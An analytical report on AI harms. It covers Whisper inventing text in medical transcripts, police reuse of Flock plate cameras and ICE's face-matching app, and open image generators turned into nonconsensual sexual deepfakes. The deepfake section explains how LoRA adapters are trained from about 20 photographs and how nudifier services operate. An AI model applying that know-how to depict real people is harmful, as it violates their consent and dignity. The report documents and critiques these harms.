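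Manual review confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. Some of these clips had invented text in only one of the two runs. Together the runs produced 312 faulty transcripts out of about 26,000, so the rate for a single run was 1.2 per cent. These figures are probably too low, because the method misses invented text that was identical in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 per cent of the faulty transcripts as harmful. About 19 per cent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 per cent contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8 per cent contained false authority, such as phrases typical of a newscaster or a link to a website. They did not design these categories for medicine, so the 38 per cent is not an estimate of how many inventions would matter to a patient. "Thank you for watching!" counts as harmful because it misrepresents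 who is speaking, but a doctor would spot it at once. A made-up drug is more dangerous in a medical record because it looks as if it belongs there, and Burke and Schellmann report that Whisper invented one called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of the aphasia clips and 1.2 per cent of the control clips. When the researchers matched the groups on age, gender, education and other traits, the rates were 1.8 and 1.1 per cent. Aphasia clips had no detectable speech for 41 per cent of their length on average, compared with 15 per cent for control clips. The evidence that pauses explain the gap is weaker than this difference suggests. Within the aphasia group, clips with invented text were 42.4 per cent silent, compared with 40.6 per cent for the rest. In the study's regression, going from 15 to 41 per cent silence raises the odds of invented text by about 28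 per cent, which is too little to explain the whole gap.

The gap also depends on the unit of measurement. Aphasia clips were twice as long as control clips but contained fewer words, 12 on average against 16. Speakers with aphasia had fewer faulty clips per hour of audio (about 4, against 5.6 for controls) but nearly twice as many per thousand words (about 1.4 against 0.76). For the same amount said to a doctor, a patient with aphasia is therefore worse off than the published percentages imply.

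### From a ten-second clip to a clinic visit

If each clip has a probability *p* of containing invented text, and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* clips contains some is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent for ten clips and 60 per cent for a fifteen-minute visit, which is 90 ten-second clips. This helps to reconcile reports that seem to conflict. A researcher at the University of Michigan told the Associated Press that he had found invented text in eight out of ten transcripts of public meetings. At 1 per cent per clip, a recording has an 80 per cent chance of containing invented text after about 27 minutes.

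Errors are probably not independent, since pauses and background noise cluster in particular recordings. In the extreme case, where either all ten clips in a recording contain invented text or none do, only 1 per cent of recordings would be affected.

There are better reasons not to apply the 60 per cent figure to clinics. Whisper improved. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 faulty clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. They also reran 250 randomly chosen clips and found one new case. The way they prepared the audio may also have contributed to the errors. Koenecke told Healthcare Brew, in *OpenAI's transcription tool Whisper makes up words patients have never said*, that silence at the start and end of a file seemed to trigger invented text, and cutting an interview into sentences creates many starts and ends. Nabla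 had also retrained the model, and a clinician receives a note based on the transcript, not the transcript itself.

Nabla (2024), in *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*, reported finding no invented text when it ran the same 187 clips through its own model. It concluded that "one cannot use Whisper's weaknesses to assess Nabla's performance". That is correct, but the test is weak evidence that Nabla's model is safe. The researchers had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, and a different model may fail on different clips. A random sample from the other 12,953 clips would have been more informative. The same objection applies to the researchers' inference that the problem was specific to OpenAI, which they based on finding no invented text when they ran the 187 clips through speech-to-text services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others.

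### Who could catch an invented sentence

Invented text does no harm if someone removes it before anyone relies on the note. Nabla's product splits each draft note into separate facts, and a language model checks them against the transcript and the information the system has about the patient. This can catch a claim that was added when the software summarised the transcript. It is much less useful against an error in the transcription itself, because the invented sentence is already in the transcript and so appears to support the claim.

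The remaining safeguard is the clinician who reviews the note. Nabla points out that this person was in the room and reviews the note soon afterwards, with the same memory they would have used to write it. This helps, but reviewing is easier to do badly than writing. A doctor writing a note has to recall each fact, but can approve a fluent draft without doing so if nothing looks wrong. Hospitals also buy scribes to save time, and careful checking reduces that saving. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which clinicians spent modestly less time on notes while the notes got longer, which left them more text to check in less time.

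In its listing in Google's Chrome store, Nabla cited the fact that clinicians edit only 5 per cent of its notes as evidence of "outstanding accuracy". Clinicians who barely read the notes would produce the same figure. Nabla also uses edits and feedback to monitor errors, and calls the result a precise measure of real-world performance, but this method counts an error that no clinician notices as a success.

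Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the Associated Press that the tool erased the audio for "data safety reasons", so a clinician who was unsure could not normally check the recording. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth". Nabla replied that storing every recording by default would create more ethical and privacy problems than it solved, and that clinicians could choose to store a particular one if their employer allowed it and the patient consented.

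The privacy concern is genuine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the same reporters that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies. Keeping the audio until the clinician signs the note would partly address both privacy and accuracy, but it would not help a patient who finds an error a year later. Burke and Schellmann reported no case of a patient injured by an invented sentence. Such a case would be very hard to establish because the consultation is confidential and the recording is gone.

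### Trials and audits since 2024

A randomised trial of Nabla's scribe began at the University of California, Los Angeles, nine days after the Associated Press published its story. Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to use Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or their usual method for two months, and reported the results in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). Doctors in the Nabla group spent 9.5 per cent less time writing notes than the control group, although they used the scribe in only 29.5 per cent of visits. DAX produced no significant time saving. Measures of burnout and workload improved in both scribe groups, but some of these improvements were too uncertain to rule out chance. Doctors reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event, but neither finding would include errors that nobody noticed.

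Other studies find benefits, though doctors may overestimate the time they save. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians reported saving hours every week, but usage records for the heaviest users showed savings of 13.6 minutes a day. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* compares more than 1,800 users with 6,770 other clinicians. The savings were again modest and unlikely to explain changes in burnout fully. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study, burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent within 30 days. A second randomised trial, by Afshar and colleagues, found less exhaustion but no significant gain in professional fulfilment, according to Consultant360. The relief to doctors seems real, if smaller than early enthusiasm suggested,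 but patients bear most of the risk of a false note.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three unnamed commercial AI scribes. Two AI models checked each suspected error and were told to reject it if they reasonably could. Even so, 31.3 per cent of the 565 resulting notes contained at least one confirmed error. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note described a physical examination of the patient's rash. A doctor among the researchers upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

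The 31.3 per cent rate depends heavily on how the team counted errors. When they replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the reviewing model confirmed 79.0 per cent of suspected errors, up from 9.3 per cent. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, would have prevented some invented names and dates, and without those two kinds of error the rate is 24.8 per cent. Still, if a third of Nabla's notes contained a failure, clinicians who edited one note in twenty would leave most of the faulty ones uncorrected.

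In Ontario, a public agency approved 20 AI scribe vendors after giving each the same two simulated recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found errors in the notes of all 20. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine made things up, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. The agency knew about the errors because its own evaluators had recorded them. But accuracy counted for 4 per cent of a vendor's score and presence in Ontario for 30 per cent, and a vendor could score zero on accuracy and still qualify.

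Patients have started to find such errors in their own records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes cases collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One patient read in a scribe's note that they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis. The test result had been "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped "null". Whisper is not named in any of these cases, and the errors include omissions and mix-ups as well as inventions. Still, the cases suggest that clinicians sign notes that contain serious errors.

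### What a written warning can do

OpenAI had less control over Whisper once a company had downloaded the model's weights, because it could not cut off access by closing an account. A company spokesperson told Healthcare IT News that OpenAI's usage policies "prohibit use in certain high-stakes decision-making contexts" for customers who use Whisper through its platform, and that the model card for the open version "includes recommendations", Fox reports in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI was working to reduce made-up text in Whisper's transcripts.

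The warning also got weaker as other companies passed the model on. OpenAI had recommended against using Whisper in high-risk domains. Microsoft advises in *openai-whisper-large*, a catalogue entry last updated in April 2025, that the model "should be used with caution" in those domains. NVIDIA describes its version as "ready for commercial use", links to OpenAI's model card, and tells anyone who downloads a model that they assume the risk of any harm.

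Nabla did know about the problem. It cited Whisper's "well-documented limitations" as its reason for training its own model, so the published information probably improved the product, though it did not keep Nabla out of medicine. The warning is unlikely to reach clinics, which see Nabla's assurances and have little reason to look up the model card of another company's product. If a doctor did find the card, Nabla could reply, with some justification, that it describes a different model. The *Loomis* warnings at least reached the judge who was about to use the score. A warning that the deployer never reads can still inform the provider, and it may later help the developer deny responsibility, but it cannot prompt a doctor to check a note.

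British regulators also leave much of the responsibility for safe use to users. In the summer of 2026 the MHRA, which regulates medical devices in the UK, issued guidance on AI scribes. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, products intended only to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while those intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. For products that are not medical devices, the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology enabled products* advises users to "carefully consider" what information and practices they need for safe use. Critics told the BMJ that this relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. As recently as May, Ontario's auditor had praised England for telling health services to use only scribes registered as medical devices. England's health safety investigator has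 since opened an inquiry into scribes, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

The auditor recommended that the software used in Ontario require clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed each note. Clinicians would then see the warning when they need it, though a busy doctor can tick a box without reading the note.

The change with the clearest measured effect was to the model itself and did not require anyone to read anything. Koenecke and colleagues think that updates OpenAI made to Whisper in late November 2023 probably explain why 175 of the 187 faulty clips came out clean the following month. Customers using Whisper through OpenAI's servers would have received such an update automatically, but a company running its own downloaded copy would have had to install it.

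## Cameras and face recognition moved from one policing purpose to another

A police officer who wants to put an existing database to a new use may need only a login. Two American surveillance systems gained new uses in roughly this way. Flock Safety's network of licence-plate cameras, sold to solve local crime, was also used to look for immigrants and, in one case, for a woman who had had an abortion. Mobile Fortify, a phone app, let immigration agents on the street use face matching that the government had developed for border and airport checks.

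### Flock and the sharing setting

Flock, founded in Atlanta in 2017, sells automated licence-plate readers to police forces, neighbourhood associations and private landowners. Each camera photographs passing vehicles, and software reads the plates and stores them with the time and place. An officer can look up where a car has been, or get an alert when a stolen car passes a camera. By 2025 Flock claimed to have customers in more than 5,000 communities and to make over 20 billion vehicle scans a month.

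The new uses came through a setting that controls who can search a police department's camera records. A department can keep the records to itself, share them with chosen departments, or join a nationwide search, which opens its records to all other members. A chief who joins to trace stolen cars across the state line also gives thousands of agencies access to those records, and their priorities and state laws may differ from his own.

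Federal immigration agents, including those at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), could get information from Flock's camera network without a contract with the company. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (Koebler and Cox, 404 Media, 2025) reported more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agents or with an apparent immigration purpose. The evidence was a log from police in Danville, Illinois, which listed searches by officers all over the country because a nationwide search includes Danville's cameras. Flock replied that its customers own their data and decide who sees it. But in August 2025 it acknowledged and paused pilot programmes with ICE's investigations arm and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

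On 9 May 2025 an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,345 cameras, some of them in states where abortion is legal. He gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The sheriff, Adam King, told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock defended the search as one for a missing person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later obtained records of the case. *Flock Safety and Texas Sheriff Claimed License Plate Search Was for a Missing Person* (2025) reports that deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the fetus and asked prosecutors whether they could charge the woman, and were told they could not. Deputies may well have also been worried about her, but the public accounts from the sheriff and Flock left out the investigation.

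Nothing malfunctioned in that search, though plate readers do make mistakes. In 2023, one misread digit led police in Española, New Mexico, to stop a 21-year-old driver and her 12-year-old sister at gunpoint. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, the motoring journalist Feder (2026) describes being wrongly flagged by Flock cameras. Better software could reduce such errors, but it would not have protected the woman in Texas and might have helped deputies find her sooner.

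### Mobile Fortify and the move from the airport to the street

CBP announced face recognition at ports of entry in 2018. Its Traveler Verification Service compares a traveller's face with photographs the government already holds. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE began using the same kind of matching through Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025. An agent photographs someone with a phone, the app sends the picture to CBP, and CBP's systems return possible matches with biographical details. If the face produces no match, the app tries contactless fingerprints, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. The results can include whether someone is under an order of removal.

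The inventory also records that CBP owns and operates the matching models, with technology from the Japanese company NEC, and that ICE "did not train, test, or evaluate" them. The app "simply displays the results". CBP, which knew the models, was therefore supplying them to ICE agents, who would use them in conditions unlike those at an airport gate. In January 2026, eight months after the launch, DHS still listed testing, an impact assessment, a fail-safe and an appeal process for ICE's use as "in progress".

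404 Media reported in July 2025 that the databases held 200 million images, while Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a total of 1.2 billion across the government databases behind the app. Neither figure shows how many faces the software searches for a given scan. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* criticizes DHS for disclosing the components piecemeal, with no single description of how they work together. DHS has told reporters that the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited CBP immigration records. Illinois and Chicago, which sued DHS in January 2026, say the app has been used more than 100,000 times.

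In at least one case, agents in Oregon scanned a woman's face twice and got two different names. One agent testified in court that he "didn't know" which was correct, according to The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*. They detained her anyway, partly because of the "possible match" and partly because she spoke Spanish and was with people they suspected of being noncitizens.

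People scanned in the street cannot opt out. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of American citizens, according to an internal document described in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes heavy use of the app during an enforcement campaign in Minnesota that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests, but does not show how many of those arrests depended on a scan.

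EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three citizens filed against DHS in July 2026, alleges that agents later began scanning people who came to watch them. One plaintiff, Nicole Cleland, says that a Border Patrol agent in Minnesota stopped his car, walked up to her and told her he had "facial recognition". The suit also alleges that DHS stores records of such observers where the system that vets travellers can access them, and has used those records to cancel people's fast-track status at airports. If so, DHS has taken information from street encounters and used it at airports, where the face matching began.

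The other change is the spread to local police. CBP offered them its own app until December 2025. In June 2026, Cox published a DHS plan for a successor that would check immigration status (*ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, 2026). The new app could go to over 1,200 local departments in 32 states and search 250 million images, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). Some departments already had access later that month, Anderson reported for NPR in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026).

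### Why a match means less on the street

A traveller at an airport gate stands still, faces the camera in good light and wants the software to succeed. CBP can prepare a short list of photographs from the passenger manifest, and the traveller is almost certainly on it. If matching fails, an officer checks the passport. An agent on the street, by contrast, may photograph a stranger at an angle, at night, while the person turns away. The stranger may not be in the database, in which case the only correct result is no match, and the agent may have no passport to check.

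The size of the database matters as much as the quality of the photograph. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 10 million comparisons. If *f* is this false-match rate and *N* is the number of faces in the database, a search for someone who is not in it will return *fN* false matches on average. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ, the same formula as for Whisper's clips.

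| Faces searched | Average false matches per scan | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (one flight) | 0.00003 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | about 1 per cent |
| 10 million | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 250 million | 25 | almost certain |

The software is the same in every row. An agency can compensate by requiring a closer resemblance before the software reports a match. To get the chance back to 1 per cent with 250 million faces, the false-match rate would have to fall to 1 in 25 billion, which is 2,500 times lower. A stricter threshold also rejects more correct matches, especially when the photograph is poor.

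Even a false match rate of 1 per cent can make a large share of the alerts wrong. Suppose agents scan 1,000 people, 20 of whom are under orders of removal. With the stricter setting, the software recognises 16 of the 20, but it also wrongly links 1 per cent of the other 980, about 10 people, to someone under such an order. The agents then have 26 alerts, 10 of them wrong.

Real systems may do much better than these invented rates, and DHS's threshold would help if it is as high as DHS suggests. But real errors are not independent, because relatives resemble one another and false match rates differ between demographic groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019). In many of them, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for some groups as for others. The results can therefore be close to useless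 for one group even when the average error rate looks acceptable.

How much this matters depends on what an agent does with a match. The DHS inventory uses the term "possible matches", and police usually describe such results in the same way, as leads to check. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told 404 Media in 2025 that ICE officials had called a match a "definitive" determination of someone's status, which an officer could trust over a birth certificate. If agents follow that rule, they lose the check on the app's errors that an airport officer has in a traveler's passport.

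### How a new use comes to cost almost nothing

A license plate camera costs roughly $3,000 a year. In May 2025, Johnson County searched a network of 83,345 cameras. Running that many itself would have cost the county about $250 million a year, and someone would have had to ask its voters for the money. Because other towns had already paid for the cameras, another search took only a few minutes of an officer's time. Officials usually have to say what a surveillance system is for when they request money for it, and sharing cameras removes the need for that request.

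Each step was small compared with what already existed, and none looked like a decision to build a national tracking system. Towns bought cameras because of car thefts. Their police turned on sharing so they could search other towns' cameras, and officers then ran searches for federal colleagues as a favour. Mobile Fortify grew the same way, from passenger matching to an app that showed CBP's results to ICE, and then to a version for local police. This is function creep of the kind Koops described, although the later steps at DHS came from an administration that openly wanted more deportations.

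The two systems may also be connected. EPIC cites DHS documents showing that the traveller-vetting system takes in plate-reader data from commercial suppliers, though it does not name Flock as one of them. A face scan may therefore lead an agent to someone's vehicle records, as Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026) warns. ICE is also making further connections easier. Kimery's *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (2026) reports that the agency is linking data across its enforcement systems and already uses 12 AI applications on top of them.

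Reuse begins well before an agency buys anything. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, Nature, 2025) traces how research on image analysis feeds into surveillance patents. It covers about 19,000 papers presented at a leading computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2021, and about 23,000 patents that cited them. The researchers read 100 papers and 100 patents closely and searched the full collection automatically for language that indicated surveillance. Of those read closely, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents involved data about people, their bodies or the spaces they use, while 1 per cent of each concerned only non-human data. The number of papers linked to surveillance-enabling patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

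Some of that rise reflects the growth of the field, and a patent may cite a paper without depending on it or ever becoming a product. The definition is also broad, since software that detects pedestrians for a car's brakes extracts data about people too. The breadth is partly justified, though, because a method that finds people for one purpose can usually find them for another. Kalluri and colleagues noticed that papers often call people "objects". This lets a researcher describe a method for following an object through a crowd without mentioning who the object is. The omission is similar to the abstraction Selbst and colleagues describe, which leaves the judge out of a risk score.

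### What police gain from reuse

The strongest argument for sharing is that criminals cross boundaries. In December 2025 a gunman killed two students at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island. A witness described a car, and police traced it with the city's Flock cameras, which helped them identify the gunman after he had left the state. A rule limiting each camera to one town's car thefts would have made that harder. Shared systems also spare small departments an expense they could not afford.

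It is less clear how often the cameras make such a difference. Flock has claimed a role in solving 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States, based on a study by its own employees. One of the outside academics who oversaw the study later told 404 Media that he had concerns about it. In a randomised experiment in two neighbouring Virginia jurisdictions, Lum and colleagues (2011) sent patrol cars with plate readers to crime hot spots and found no detectable fall in crime. The experiment measured deterrence and predated networks of fixed cameras, so it does not rule out a benefit to detectives.

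DHS lists faster identification, including in support of victims, as the benefit of Mobile Fortify. That is plausible when an agent meets someone without papers, and a correct match could help a citizen get released quickly. But speed is also a reason to scan more people, and without published error rates nobody outside the government can weigh the two effects against each other.

Benefits in one use do not justify all the others. The Providence search supports access for murder investigations, but it has little bearing on whether a Texas deputy should be able to look for a woman in Illinois, where what she did is legal.

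### Purpose limits and the people who write the purposes

Purpose limitation, a core rule of European data protection law, allows an organisation to use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them, or for a compatible one. The American Privacy Act of 1974 applies a looser version to federal agencies. They may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose the law gives them. Before using records in a new way, they must publish a notice and allow at least 30 days for comment. They may not keep records of how people exercise their right to free speech, unless the record-keeping falls within an authorised law enforcement activity.

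Much then depends on how broadly an agency describes its purposes. The notice for the traveller-vetting system, last revised in 2012, is mostly about passengers and cargo, but it also lets DHS use the data to "otherwise assist in the enforcement of the laws enforced or administered by DHS". Immigration law is one of those, so DHS can argue that an immigration check in Minneapolis falls within the original purpose. It is harder to argue that for recording people merely because they watched federal agents from a pavement, and if DHS did that, EPIC has the stronger argument. The suit, which asks the court to strike the policy down, came about a year after agents started using the app.

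DHS once had a more specific rule, a September 2023 directive that barred it from using face recognition for wide-scale monitoring or to target people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The directive disappeared from the department's website in February 2025, three months before Mobile Fortify went live. DHS can remove limits it sets for itself, which is a reason to put them in statute. The *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*, a bill from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, would confine the apps to ports of entry and give DHS 12 hours to delete a citizen's image.

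However, a law alone does not prevent police from sharing data. Since 2024 Illinois has forbidden police to share plate-reader data for immigration enforcement or abortion investigations, yet the Texas search reached cameras in Illinois through a sharing setting that did not account for the law.

Federal rules on AI have had a similar problem. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards such as testing and appeals in place for high-impact systems, or stop using them. DHS updated its AI inventory in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It filled in most of the missing safeguard entries but did not say which safeguards had applied to those systems in the meantime. It also changed ICE's own plate-reading tool, in operation since September 2025, back to a "pilot" and deleted the tool's safeguard entries. Pilots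 are exempt from the minimum requirements if they are sufficiently limited. DHS gave no reason for the change.

### Logs, filters and cancelled contracts

Audit logs have been the most useful safeguard, though mainly for journalists. Without Danville's log, the 4,000 immigration searches might have remained unknown. EFF examined some 12 million logged searches and found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with political protests. But a log records a search only after it has happened, and the officer running the search enters the reason. A log can also record the wrong person. 404 Media reported in 2025 that a federal drug agent had run immigration searches using the password of a local officer in Palos Heights, Illinois.

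After the Texas case, Flock introduced filters that block searches mentioning abortion or immigration where state law forbids them. The filter would have blocked the Johnson County officer's search because he stated its purpose, but it would not block an officer who typed "missing person", which is how Flock later described the same search. Turning off nationwide sharing is more reliable because it does not depend on officers describing their searches honestly, but it also means losing the ability to search other towns' cameras, which made sharing attractive.

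Like the warnings on COMPAS scores, a rule that a match is only a lead works only if the people it is meant to restrain follow it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a rule when they arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face match. He was not at the bank at the time, and prosecutors dropped the charges. Osorio alleges that the detective did not properly verify the match. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit go ahead in November 2026, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective could not claim immunity at this stage. This gives other officers a personal reason to check a match, which an internal policy may not. The ruling does not help people whom agents scan and then let go, because they object to the scan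 itself and the 15 years of storage.

Towns that distrust all of these controls can stop using Flock. Secure Justice, a campaign group, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped the company since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). That is only about 4 per cent of the 5,000 communities Flock claimed in 2025, and some may return. The Los Angeles police let their contract expire in July while seeking stronger data protections, according to Police1's *LAPD allows Flock contract to expire amid talks over terms, privacy protections* (2026). Flock has more reason to offer better terms to a customer that large than to one small town.

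Cancelling a town's contract protects residents only on roads where no neighbouring town, shopping centre or homeowners' association has its own camera. It also may not remove the town's cameras promptly. Plymouth, the city where Flock's cameras had wrongly flagged Feder, cancelled its contract in autumn 2026. A month later the company would not say when it would collect the hardware, so the police chief unplugged it.

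## Openly released image generators used to make sexual images of real people

Companies and research groups released image generators with open weights for illustration, design and study. Once people have downloaded a generator, its developer cannot shut off their copies. Some people have used these generators to make sexual images of real people, nearly all of them women and girls, without their consent. These images are a kind of deepfake, a realistic fake picture or video of an identifiable person. A nudifier is software that makes a clothed person in an ordinary photograph appear naked.

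### From a base model to a paid service

To train an image generator, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to remove the noise. It can then turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a written description. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the best-known open generator, in 2022, and Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024. Face-swapping programs, which put one person's face onto footage of another, are older, and several are available as free code.

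Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on their own pictures. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction. If one layer of the model is a grid of numbers *W* with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, LoRA replaces it with *W* + *BA*, where *B* has 1,000 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. The user then trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The result is a small file called an adapter, which people can make on a home computer and share with others to add to their own copies of the base model. Many adapters let the model reproduce a drawing style or a fictional character, but an adapter can also let it reproduce a particular woman's face. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found uploaders who said they had needed only 20 photographs.

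Hosting sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face let people publish adapters. Other people build websites around the models, where a customer only has to upload a photo and pay. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 nudifier services built on open-source models. These services depend on ordinary internet companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites an audit of 85 nudifier sites in which the publication Indicator found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 let customers sign in with Google. Indicator put the trade's value at over $36 million.

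Customers find commercial nudifiers through search engines and forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines 3,683 posts mentioning them in six Reddit communities devoted to sexual AI images. Such posts made up 41.5 per cent of all posts in one community. Most of the ten busiest promoters shared referral links to more than one app, so some of the apparent enthusiasm for these apps was advertising.

In this chain, only the nudifier's operator has to intend the result. Stability AI built a tool for making pictures, and Google built a sign-in button for any website to use.

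### Counts of models and surveys of victims

Hawkins and colleagues collected the public records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with nearly 15 million downloads. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also checked 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux by hand and classed about 2,080 as deepfake models, 96 per cent of which depicted women.

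These figures count tools, not the images people made with them. The team generated no images, for ethical reasons, and one downloaded model may produce a single harmless portrait or thousands of explicit pictures. It is also unclear how many of the models were made for sexual use. Uploaders tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2 per cent "nude", but Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit tags.

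Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hosting sites up to May 2026, using keywords from the sites' own lists of prohibited or restricted content, and sorted the results with a language model. They found 23,947 models that openly advertised a prohibited or restricted use, counting versions and copies separately, but only 935 that advertised the likeness of a real person. That is 97 per cent fewer than Hawkins and colleagues found, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Hawkins and colleagues counted everything under one tag, while a keyword search finds only models whose descriptions reveal their use. By 2026 all seven sites with a written policy restricted models of real people, which probably led to the removal of some models and made other uploaders word their descriptions more carefully.

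Wang and colleagues also classed 1,105 models as offering sexual depictions of minors. That label does not separate drawings from realistic images, so the figure does not show how many of the models are tools for making realistic abuse material.

Surveys measure the harm more directly, but still imprecisely. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13 per cent of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Neither figure is the share of teenagers who have been victims, because hundreds of students can hear about the same image and "experienced" may include seeing a picture of someone else. Both figures still suggest that the problem has reached ordinary schools.

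### What open weights change

As with Whisper, the developer of an open image generator cannot recall a downloaded copy, see how it is used, or cut off someone who misuses it. Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses*, give the example of WizardLM 2, a language model that Microsoft released and promptly deleted because nobody had tested it for toxic output. People had already downloaded and reshared it, under a licence that Microsoft could not withdraw.

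A developer may also learn about a serious defect long after release. In December 2023 a Stanford investigation, which Gagnon and colleagues cite, found child abuse material in data used to train image generators. By then, copies of Stable Diffusion had been circulating for more than a year.

Hosting sites can remove a model, but it may reappear elsewhere. Civitai tightened its content rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large batch of its models appeared on CivArchive, an index with no published content policy. Wang and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the models in their study were copies from other hosting sites, and that 12 per cent were still available after their original host had banned them. Uploads of new models of this kind to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

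The same study found that CivArchive mostly links to files stored elsewhere, and that the 3,820 files traced to Hugging Face came from only 424 accounts. One user had uploaded 975 of Civitai's deepfake models. Hosts could therefore remove a good part of the supply by closing a few hundred accounts, although some of the users would open new ones. Civitai has reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic depictions of minors. Nobody can delete the copies that people have already downloaded, but most users depend on easy access to the files, which hosts can restrict.

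### Licences that forbid named uses

Some developers forbid certain uses in a model's licence. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lets anyone use, alter and share a model, but it lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions. Stability AI released the first Stable Diffusion under such a licence, which forbids breaking the law, exploiting minors and harassing people, among other things. A developer could in principle enforce these terms in court, whereas OpenAI's model card for Whisper only gave advice.

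There is little direct evidence on whether users obey such licences, but the record of hosting sites is discouraging. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people shown, yet Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake models there, and none of the descriptions they examined mentioned consent. Civitai's rule applied only to the example images on the site, so a model could stay up if its sample pictures were decent. Hosts can see the file, the model's name and the uploader's account, while a developer trying to enforce a licence has none of this information unless somebody passes it on.

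No developer of a major image generator appears to have sued a nudifier website for breaching a Responsible AI License (RAIL). A developer that sued would have to identify an anonymous operator, prove which model the website was using, and pay for the case even though it had lost no money.

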